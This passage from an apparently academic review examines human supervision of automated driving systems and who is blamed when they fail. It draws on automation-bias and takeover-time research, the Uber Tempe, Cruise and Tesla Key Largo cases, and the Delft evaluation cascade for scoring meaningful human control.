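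Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both monitoring an automated process and taking it over. Even a highly motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice and an up-to-date picture of the process, which operators build by running it themselves. Operators can also hardly judge in real time whether a computer has decided correctly if designers installed it because it decides faster or better than a person.

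A more reliable machine may therefore leave its supervisor less prepared to intervene, because it gives them less practice. If a car needs correction once every 10,000 kilometres and its owner drives 15,000 kilometres a year, the owner practises correcting it about once every eight months, without warning.

Crash reports fit this argument but do not prove it. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* uses news reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distraction contributed to 28.7 per cent of the reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation, against 9.8 per cent of other crashes. Speeding was also more common (24.0 against 13.1 per cent), so the drivers may have differed in other ways. Reporters may also look harder for a distracted driver when the car was partly driving itself.

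### How long it takes to take over

*Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, reviews research up to about 2017 on how quickly drivers can resume control. The distances in the table are for a car travelling at 120 km/h.

| What researchers measured | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers' response to an emergency under partial automation | 1.2 to 15 seconds | 40 to 500 metres |
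| Warning that drivers need to take over safely, according to Gold and colleagues | 7 seconds | 233 metres |
| Warning after which Damböck and colleagues found no significant difference from manual driving | 8 seconds | 267 metres |
| Takeover at the driver's own pace, with no emergency | 1.9 to 25.7 seconds | 63 to 857 metres |
| Time until the driver steers steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds | 1.2 to 1.3 kilometres |

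Drivers do not regain full control as soon as they take the wheel back from an automated system. They make most of their errors in the seconds right after the takeover, and they may need more than a kilometre of motorway before they steer steadily.

The spread of drivers' response times matters as much as the average. If a carmaker times its warning to suit the median driver, half of all drivers will respond too late, so Eriksson and Stanton want designers to consider the slowest drivers as well. Researchers ran many of these experiments in simulators, and cars and drivers' familiarity with them have changed since, so the exact times may be out of date.

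### Checking a machine's advice

Many supervisors approve or reject a system's recommendations rather than operate a vehicle. Like the button-presser at the console, they may be in the loop without being able to control the system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute this partly to the system's speed and the amount of information it uses.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it, missing events that it failed to announce. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even though these contradicted their training and their other instruments, which were always right.

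Experience somewhat reduces supervisors' tendency to follow a machine's wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82 to about 45 per cent.

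Oversight worked better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied an American child maltreatment hotline. Software gave each case a risk score, and staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff also had information of their own from dealing with the caller. This fits Leveson's condition that a controller needs a way to observe the process, and it suggests that a supervisor who gets information only from the machine will have trouble noticing its mistakes.

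### Who gets the blame

Blaming supervisors seems unfair if they often cannot do what is asked of them. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied whether the public considers this when assigning blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and excluded twelve who failed attention checks.

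Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn, whose partly automated car had been driving without trouble for a long time. The car then met a situation it could not handle and asked Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn failed to do so, and the car crashed. Only Robyn's behaviour beforehand differed:

- Robyn was paying full attention to the car and the road.
- Robyn was looking for a podcast for a few seconds.
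- Robyn was thinking about dinner for a few seconds.
- Robyn was reading news articles on the car's screen for a few minutes.
- Robyn was daydreaming about a holiday.

Participants rated Robyn's awareness of the situation and ability to deal with it on scales from 0 to 100. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and its manufacturer each were for the crash.

The coefficients of Beckers and colleagues' statistical model imply that participants rated Robyn's ability at about 75 when Robyn was attentive, 45 after a short distraction and 37 after a long one. They evidently understood that distraction makes it harder to take over, yet they held the distracted Robyn more responsible, at roughly 80 to 90 points compared with about 70 when attentive. The model puts responsibility about 65 points lower for the car and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for Robyn. Participants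 did not shift blame to the car or the manufacturer when Robyn was less able to act.

Ability itself had no detectable effect on blame. Responsibility fell by an estimated 0.07 points for each point of lost ability, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.23. Even at the top of that range, losing 40 points of ability would have reduced Robyn's responsibility by only about nine points. Participants also blamed Robyn about equally for choosing a distraction and for a wandering mind, though the data are compatible with a difference of up to ten points. The comparison of long and short distractions is less certain, because Beckers and colleagues also wrote "a few seconds" in their summary of the long daydream, possibly by mistake.

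Beckers and colleagues assume that a driver's responsibility should not exceed their ability to control the car. Many participants instead wrote that Robyn had chosen to use such a car, had accepted the duty to supervise it and should have known from the manual what to expect. This resembles the argument about the drunk driver. It gives some reason to blame a driver who opens a news article, but much less reason to blame one whose mind wanders, because nobody decides to let that happen, and drivers may not know that supervising a reliable machine makes it more likely.

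Participants may not have known this either. Of the 250 participants, 137 had never driven a partly automated car and 64 did so rarely, and the stories did not mention the research on attention. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether people would blame the driver less if they knew about it. The word "cannot" in their title also relies on that research, since participants thought even the most distracted Robyn had some chance of avoiding the crash.

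The participants had a median age of 25 and judged a fictional crash, so their ratings do not predict what a court would decide. But the results agree with earlier studies cited by Beckers and colleagues, which found that people shift the blame to the car or its manufacturer when a fully autonomous car gives its occupant no way to override it. Having a steering wheel therefore seems to make people blame the driver even when the driver has little chance to use it, as in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

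### What Tesla drivers reported

Sina Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving software, FSD Beta, which also changed lanes and made turns in towns. The interviews, which lasted 78 minutes on average, did not mention meaningful human control, but Lucas Suryana and colleagues later examined 99 of the transcripts for signs of tracking and tracing. They published two studies. Both studies use the same interviews, so they cannot independently confirm each other.

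Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched for passages in which drivers described how the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes or kept to its lane, and also said whether they felt safe or trusted it. They counted the driver's reasons as tracked if the car did what the driver expected, such as changing lanes smoothly. Adding up their figures for all four tasks gives the following totals:

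| The driver | Reasons tracked | Reasons not tracked |
|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 41 | 13 |
| Felt unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusted the car | 22 | 2 |
| Lacked trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers said they felt unsafe, the car had not done what they expected. But of the 50 passages about safety in which the car did not do what drivers expected, they still felt safe in 13. One driver felt safe because they kept a foot on the accelerator and could quickly override sudden braking. Another was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that looked no faster but turned out to be faster about ten seconds later. The first driver was relying on narrow control, while the second was coming to trust the car's decisions over their own, so feeling safe is poor evidence that a person is in control.

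The numbers are counts of passages, not people, and a keyword search misses drivers who used other words. A more basic difficulty is that tracking concerns what a car *would* do if people's reasons were different, while drivers in an interview can only report what they remember it doing.

In the second study, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) turned tracking and tracing into criteria for evaluating the cars. To assess tracking, they examined whether each of four safety features worked as Tesla described and made drivers feel safe. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did both in more than 80 per cent of the relevant passages. Emergency braking and collision warnings did so less consistently. One driver was grateful that the car had braked for something they had not seen, while others complained that it braked for nothing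 or would have driven over debris. Sometimes a feature worked as intended but still worried the driver, as when the car stayed in its lane but passed very close to parked vehicles.

This method treats a driver's feeling of safety as a sign that the car tracks the driver's expectations. The 2024 results give reason to doubt that, because drivers felt safe when the car did not do what they expected.

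Suryana and colleagues assessed tracing against Tesla's instructions to drivers, asking whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to correct the car and accepted responsibility for it. Drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it, and one expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot. Their behaviour was less consistent. Drivers reported keeping both hands on the wheel in 39 cases and one hand in 13. One driver rested their hands under the wheel on clear motorways and jiggled it whenever a reminder appeared. Many drivers were more alert with FSD Beta, which they thought might make a mistake at any time, than with Autopilot on the motorway.

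Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers became less ready to intervene as their confidence grew, as Bainbridge would have expected. This effect could outweigh improvements in the software. Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 kilometres and an alert driver fails to correct one in a hundred, causing a crash every 10,000 kilometres. If engineers improve the software so that it makes a mistake only every 1,000 kilometres, but the driver relaxes and misses one in five, there will be a crash every 5,000 kilometres. The interviews contain no crash rates, so they cannot show whether the effect is ever this large.

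Suryana and colleagues also conclude that neither system is fully under meaningful human control. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion for tracing, because they treated the driver as the accountable person because Tesla does so, while someone else, such as a Tesla engineer, could also meet the tracing condition. The interviews show that many drivers do not do the job Tesla gives them, which is a different and better-supported finding. The interviews may understate this problem, because Tesla accepted drivers into FSD Beta partly based on their safety scores, and people do not always tell interviewers when they were not paying attention.

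### Twelve experts and an armed drone

Researchers can also ask people what role a supervisor ought to have. Verdiesen invited 33 experts on autonomous weapons to an online exercise for her dissertation. Fourteen experts from the Dutch defence ministry, research, policy, industry and a non-governmental organisation took part, and twelve gave usable answers.

The experts read about an autonomous armed drone protecting soldiers who are clearing a road of explosives. The drone detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. The experts ranked six options from most to least acceptable, discussed which values each one promoted or threatened, and then ranked them again.

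| Option | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Drone recognises weapons aimed at the soldiers and only warns them | 1 | 1 |
| Drone recognises the weapons and asks permission to attack | 2 | 2 |
| Drone also identifies three opponents by their faces, with 99 per cent confidence, and asks the commander's permission | 3 | 3 |
| Drone recognises the weapons and attacks automatically | 4 | 5 |
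| Drone also identifies the opponents by their faces and attacks automatically | 5 | 4 |
| None of these is acceptable | 6 | 6 |

The group's ranking changed only slightly after the discussion, and most participants said they had not meant to change theirs. No second group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between, so it is unclear whether the discussion caused the change. The preference for a human decision was more stable, but it reflects the views of only twelve specialists.

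The experts judged how acceptable the arrangement was, which does not show that the human decision would be a good one. A commander who receives three matched faces and a request to attack has little time and may know only what the drone reports. Skitka's and Dratsch's participants often accepted wrong advice under easier conditions. A different experiment would be needed to test how well a commander performs in this arrangement.

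### Better interfaces, training and task design

Human factors researchers generally treat such results as a reason to redesign the supervisor's job. Banks and colleagues describe how designers can divide tasks between person and machine so that people keep control and skill. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise want engineers to match a system to its users' technical and psychological abilities.

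Damböck's experiment offers some encouraging evidence. Drivers given eight seconds' warning took over about as well as in manual driving, so the same people can succeed or fail depending on the design. But a car can give that warning only if it detects eight seconds ahead that the driver will be needed, and it cannot warn of an obstacle it has failed to detect.

Good displays may also help. One Tesla driver with no peripheral vision on the right said that the screen and the blind-spot display made it harder to merge into another car by accident. Others compared the screen with the view through the window, so they could notice what the car had missed. Another driver, who had often found Autopilot in the wrong lane, gained confidence when it suggested lane changes and waited for confirmation. These are the drivers' own impressions, and nobody compared these drivers with similar ones who lacked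 the displays.

The best results come from reversing the roles, so that the person drives and the machine monitors. Suryana and colleagues cite Cicchino (2017), who found that collision warnings and automatic emergency braking significantly reduce front-to-rear crashes. This makes sense if Bainbridge is right, since a machine's monitoring does not get worse during a long wait for a rare event. But this approach restores control by automating less, and it does little for a driver whose car already steers itself.

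For those drivers, Suryana and colleagues suggest training with realistic scenarios, attention checks that a driver cannot pass by resting a hand on the wheel, and stricter reminders on motorways, where people relax most. Beckers and colleagues mention shared control, in which the person and the automation steer together, so the person never leaves the task entirely. The proposals are reasonable, but neither study tested them.

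Bainbridge had already noticed that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. Few drivers will pay to practise for an emergency they never expect to face, so a manufacturer or licensing authority would have to require the training. Restoring the driver's control would then depend partly on these organisations.

None of these studies tested a regulator or a company, so they don't show that such organisations would control the car better than the driver does. The organisations' staff are human supervisors too. An official who reads crash reports every month is also watching for rare events and may rely on the company's summary much as the radiologists relied on the software, although the official has weeks to think instead of seconds.

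## What accident and incident investigations show

Experiments show how well people supervise machines under conditions researchers choose. After an accident, investigators and courts can also examine what the company decided and what the authorities allowed. Their findings sometimes show which of the people listed by Abbink and colleagues, from the user to the legislator, had a chance to prevent the harm.

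### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in the car, sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures.

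The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. It was travelling at about 71 km/h when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path or planned action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
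| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around it |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |

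The sensors worked, but the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. It also assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and she was not near one. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the car failed to track the fact that she was crossing, so it could not respond to the reason everyone involved had for stopping.

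Uber's engineers had also limited the car's braking, because false alarms might make it brake hard unnecessarily. In an emergency, the software first waited one second, without alerting the operator, to check the hazard and give her time to take over. It then braked hard only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed down gently.

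The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, without the second rule, braking at once at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. This ignores another of Uber's limits, on how quickly the braking force could build up, which would have removed most of the benefit. The engineers would have had to relax both limits, as they did after the crash.

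The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, reached a similar conclusion in tests with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

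### What the operator could have done

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip, although Uber prohibited phone use. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but records show no interaction with it at that time.

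The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg, and needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. The investigators therefore calculated that an attentive driver had 1.9 seconds after the bend to start braking. This estimate is cautious because a braking car takes longer to reach the point of impact. Based on stopping distance, the driver would have had about 2.6 seconds.

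The estimate assumes a driver who is ready to brake. Research reviewed by Banks and colleagues showed that drivers of partly automated cars can take much longer to respond, so even an operator who was watching the road might have acted too late. Vasquez began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The NTSB describes Vasquez's behaviour both as deliberate distraction and as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Both descriptions can be true, since some operators would predictably stop watching, as Bainbridge's work suggests, and Vasquez still chose to stream a show. That predictability is a reason to ask what Uber did about the risk, but it does not fully excuse her.

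### What Uber knew

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras filmed operators throughout their trips, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber also reduced the crew from two people to one. The second person had used a laptop to record unusual events, but a new tablet made this simple enough for the driver to do. Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed Herzberg and would probably have noticed the television show. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, still used two people.

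Uber also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians, and it used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them, but its software made no provision for them. This division of work would have been reasonable if the operators had been reliable, but Uber weakened its checks on the operators while depending on them to correct the software.

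No one at Uber's self-driving unit worked solely on assessing such risks. The head of operations also acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB attributes the unit's poor risk assessment and oversight to an inadequate safety culture (an organisation's shared values and habits around safety).

Uber's later changes show that other options had been available. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second wait, brought back the second operator and installed cameras that triggered a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also created a separate safety department. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the wait, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this does not show that the same change would have worked at 70 km/h.

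### What the authorities asked

Arizona required almost nothing of companies that tested self-driving cars with a person inside. A 2015 order from the governor required only that someone, inside or outside the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary. A second order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing empty cars, but Uber always had an operator on board and so submitted nothing.

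Arizona had the power to stop Uber's tests, and eight days after the crash the governor ordered the state's transport department to suspend them. Of Leveson's four conditions for control, the state mainly lacked observation, because it had never asked how Uber supervised its operators or what the software did in an emergency.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor assessed them. By the time the NTSB finished its investigation, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

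A review before testing might have made a difference. When Pennsylvania introduced one after the crash, officials asked all six applicants for more documents or explanations before granting a permit. For tests above 40 km/h, they wanted either a second operator or evidence of enhanced training. But nobody knows whether Arizona's officials would have asked the right questions in 2017, and the NTSB found no comprehensive studies of whether such state rules work.

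The city of Tempe also played a small part. The central reservation beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, next to signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city had little warning before the crash, since no pedestrian had been injured or killed on that stretch in the previous ten years. It later replaced the bricks with rocks.

### One conviction

In 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk. Methamphetamine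 may have impaired her judgement.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges over the crash. A county prosecutor announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, and the plea agreement would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, as the Arizona broadcaster ABC15 reported.

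The plea established that Vasquez had committed an offence, but not how much of the responsibility was hers. Because there was no trial, no jury heard about the disabled brakes or the missing second operator.

### Cruise and what the regulator heard

In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. A human driver in another car hit the woman first, threw her into the robotaxi's path and fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began a standard manoeuvre to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres while she was trapped underneath.

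Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because it clears the road. Here the software followed a reasonable rule but had misidentified what had happened. A human driver might have made the same mistake for a moment, but would probably have got out to look. Cruise later recalled its cars and changed the software so they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

Cruise and the regulators disagreed about what the company had told them the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said that Cruise had not shown it the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that staff had tried to do so, but that a poor internet connection had interfered. It also found that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud, although more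 than a hundred employees already knew of it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

On 24 October, three weeks after the accident, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a further $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which would end the case if Cruise kept to the terms.

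Unlike Arizona in 2018, California had a permit that it could withdraw and required the company to report crashes, but the department still depended on the company for information about the accident. This supports the requirement that information about a system should reach a body able to act on it, and suggests that a regulator needs the raw recordings as well as the company's account. The financial penalties concerned Cruise's reports rather than the manoeuvre that injured the woman. It is easier for prosecutors to prove that a report left something out than that a design decision was criminal.

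### How a jury divided the fault

A Florida jury had to decide what percentage of the responsibility for a fatal crash belonged to the driver and what percentage to the carmaker. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

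McGee admitted fault and settled with the victims separately. In the case against Tesla, the victims' lawyers argued that the company had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had failed to monitor them closely enough and had exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla replied that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car at the time would have prevented the crash.

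In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at 129 million dollars, so Tesla's share was about 43 million. The jury added 200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about 243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

McGee was assigned twice as much fault as Tesla, but most of what Tesla had to pay was punishment for its own conduct, so the payments don't simply reflect the shares of fault. The NTSB had already warned about such conduct after the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, when it cited the driver's overreliance on automation and asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of detecting whether drivers were paying attention.

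The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for a crash even when the driver was also at fault. It does not provide a formula for other cases, because another jury might have chosen different percentages on the same evidence, and because civil liability requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had only limited control. This protects the system's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

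One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots' errors and gave less attention to the sensors, which Airbus had begun to replace on other aircraft, and to the controls, which did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over as designed, so only the crew could officially be judged to have failed.

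Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of a widely reported accident.

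The Uber case fits this expectation. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could be charged. The NTSB later found much to criticise in Uber, but only Vasquez was prosecuted. Beckers and colleagues found a similar readiness to blame the driver in their survey. However, the case fits the definition only partly, because Vasquez deserved some blame: she could see the road, had working brakes and decided to watch a show. The idea is better at explaining why the people who removed the second operator and left the recordings unchecked faced no comparable proceedings.

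McGee also had real control over his car, and the jury did not clear Tesla. In the Cruise case, there was no operator to blame, and the company itself had to answer to its regulators. The human driver who hit the woman first was to blame for that collision, but that did not explain why the robotaxi then dragged her. Together, the cases suggest that people most readily blame an operator who has also done something wrong, which makes it harder to notice what others did.

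| Party | What it could have done | What it knew beforehand | How it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Watched the road and braked | That Uber banned phones and relied on her to intervene | Conviction and probation |
| Uber | Kept the second operator and Volvo's braking, checked the recordings | That operators used phones and pedestrians crossed anywhere | Suspension in Arizona, public criticism, no criminal charge |
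| Arizona | Reviewed Uber's plans before the tests | Very little, since it did not ask | Criticism and recommendations from the NTSB |
| Cruise | Made the car stay still, told regulators about the dragging | That the car had dragged the woman, before it met the regulators | Suspension, financial penalties, postponed prosecution |
| McGee | Watched the road and stopped | That he had to supervise the car | Settlement, 67 per cent of the fault |
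| Tesla | Restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better | That the NTSB had warned of overreliance | 33 per cent of the fault, about 243 million dollars in damages |

### What cases cannot establish

Accident files cannot show how often supervision works, because investigators study events in which something went wrong, not those in which an operator brakes in time. Crash rates calculated from these files have a similar problem, since a route selected because someone died there will always look dangerous. Uber's test cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip covered the full 18-kilometre loop, that is one death in 900,000 kilometres, about a hundred times the rate of one per 100 million kilometres assumed earlier for human drivers.

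Some causes are easier to demonstrate than others. Engineers can simulate the last seconds of a crash with different brakes, and investigators can calculate how long an attentive driver would have had to react. They can't run a similar test of how the previous two years would have gone if Uber had had a proper safety department or Arizona had required a strict permit. Evidence about the operator and the device will therefore usually be more precise than evidence about the company or the state, even where the company or the state mattered more.

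The form of an official finding has a similar effect. The NTSB named the operator's failure as the probable cause and listed everything else as contributing factors, although the same facts would support a different order. Elish cites the aviation investigator Jerome Lederer, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" does not explain why an accident happened. He wanted categories that recorded how an aircraft's design, for example, had led to the error. A reader can easily take "probable cause" to mean "person responsible", even though the NTSB says it does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

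Investigators also depend on the companies they investigate. Uber supplied the crash data and the simulation in which its improved software avoided Herzberg, and Volvo simulated its own brakes. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation, which gave the NTSB technical knowledge it would otherwise have lacked. In the Cruise case, the most detailed account of the company's conduct came from a law firm that Cruise paid. Both reports criticise the companies severely, which is some reason to trust them, but outsiders could not easily have discovered anything the companies left out.

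## Attempts to design and measure wider control

A requirement to keep a car under society's control is of little use to engineers unless they can tell whether a design meets it. A group of researchers, most of them at Delft, has tried to turn tracking and tracing into methods engineers can apply.

### Verdicts without numbers

The group's early attempts used words rather than scores. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) examines convoys in which trucks follow each other electronically, 0.3 seconds apart, which is less than 7 metres at 80 km/h. The driver of a following truck has to monitor the truck, but sees little besides the one in front and cannot react within 0.3 seconds. Calvert and his co-authors therefore make two recommendations that an engineer can act on without a score: the leading driver should be responsible for sudden evasive action,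 and should have good information about how the software works.

The arrangement also gives the leading driver power over where everyone goes. In a fictional example, the leader passes the signposted exit because he dislikes it, and tells nobody. Some of the drivers behind him notice, take the wheel and exit in time. The others follow him into a provincial town, miss their delivery and lose their jobs.

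*Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* gives yes-or-no verdicts on three crashes of partly automated cars, including the Uber crash in Tempe. None of the cars braked suitably for the obstacle ahead, so all three failed the tracking condition. On tracing, the paper finds that the drivers could be expected to know that others might blame them, but probably misjudged their own ability to react. The manufacturers knew the limits of their systems, but mostly used disclaimers to avoid responsibility.

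The paper extends its conclusion to partly automated cars in general. Three crashes are weak evidence for this, and the research on human supervisors supports it better.

### The evaluation cascade

Calvert and other members of the group also devised the evaluation cascade, which scores tracing instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor, typically an engineer or a policymaker, lists the people who might control the system, such as the driver and the designers, and scores each from 0 to 5 on four aspects.

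Only the highest score for each aspect counts, because one capable person may be enough. The assessor then works down the list, at each step taking the lower of that aspect's score and the result so far. A low score therefore limits every later result. The table shows the results for a car that either a person or software can drive.

| Aspect | Result |
|---|---|
| A. Exercise of operational control | 5 |
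| B. Involvement of a human | 4 |
| C. Ability to understand and use the system | 2 |
| D. Understanding of one's moral responsibility for it | 2 |

The car's final score is 2 out of 5. If each letter stands for the highest score that anyone achieves for that aspect, the whole procedure comes down to

*T* = min(*A*, *B*, *C*, *D*)

Better training might raise this car's score, but better steering software would not, because the weakness is in what people understand. However, in a discussion with members of the Delft group, eleven Dutch driving examiners said that nobody takes responsibility for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars.

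The cascade has a statistical advantage over an average because taking the highest and lowest scores only requires assessors to rank the scores, whereas an average also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. But assessors still have to decide whether a 3 for understanding the system is as good as a 3 for understanding one's responsibility, and they may disagree.

More seriously, the highest scores can come from different people. Suppose a manufacturer's engineer scores 5 for understanding the system but 1 for understanding their responsibility, and the driver scores 1 and 5. The cascade takes the 5 from each, so the car can get full marks. Yet the tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding, and neither does. The same split between drivers and manufacturers led to the negative verdicts on the three crashes. Assessors could avoid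 the problem by taking each person's lower score and then using the highest of these, which would give this car a 1.

The scoring of the first two aspects is also odd, because assessors are supposed to use the highest score of any human, but Santoni de Sio and colleagues attribute the 5 and the 4 to the car's automated driving system. They may mean the people who designed it. If they mean the software, a car can get full marks for operational control even when no human is steering.

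### Correcting a system over time

A system's score can become outdated as companies change their software and drivers change their habits. In *Designing automated vehicle and traffic systems towards meaningful human control*, Calvert, Johnsen and George (2024) look for ways to keep improving human control, starting with lessons from other forms of transport.

Airlines introduced automation gradually, in collaboration with its users, and reported incidents systematically. The two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, show what can happen when automation is not introduced this way. Sensors connected to a new automatic system failed, and the pilots did not know it was on board. Unmanned aircraft, which developed outside regular aviation, have about a hundred times as many accidents as piloted general aircraft. Calvert, Johnsen and George attribute this mainly to poorly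 designed controls and displays, though the two kinds of aircraft also differ in other ways.

Their method, operational process design, divides a traffic system into parts and identifies who can change each part. Calvert describes two kinds of change:

- In explicit distal updating, people at a distance from the car decide to change it or the driver's role. A regulator may require longer stops at crossings, for example, and the manufacturer then sends out new software.
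- In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the car learns from experience. A driver may notice that the car brakes late on wet roads and start to take over sooner.

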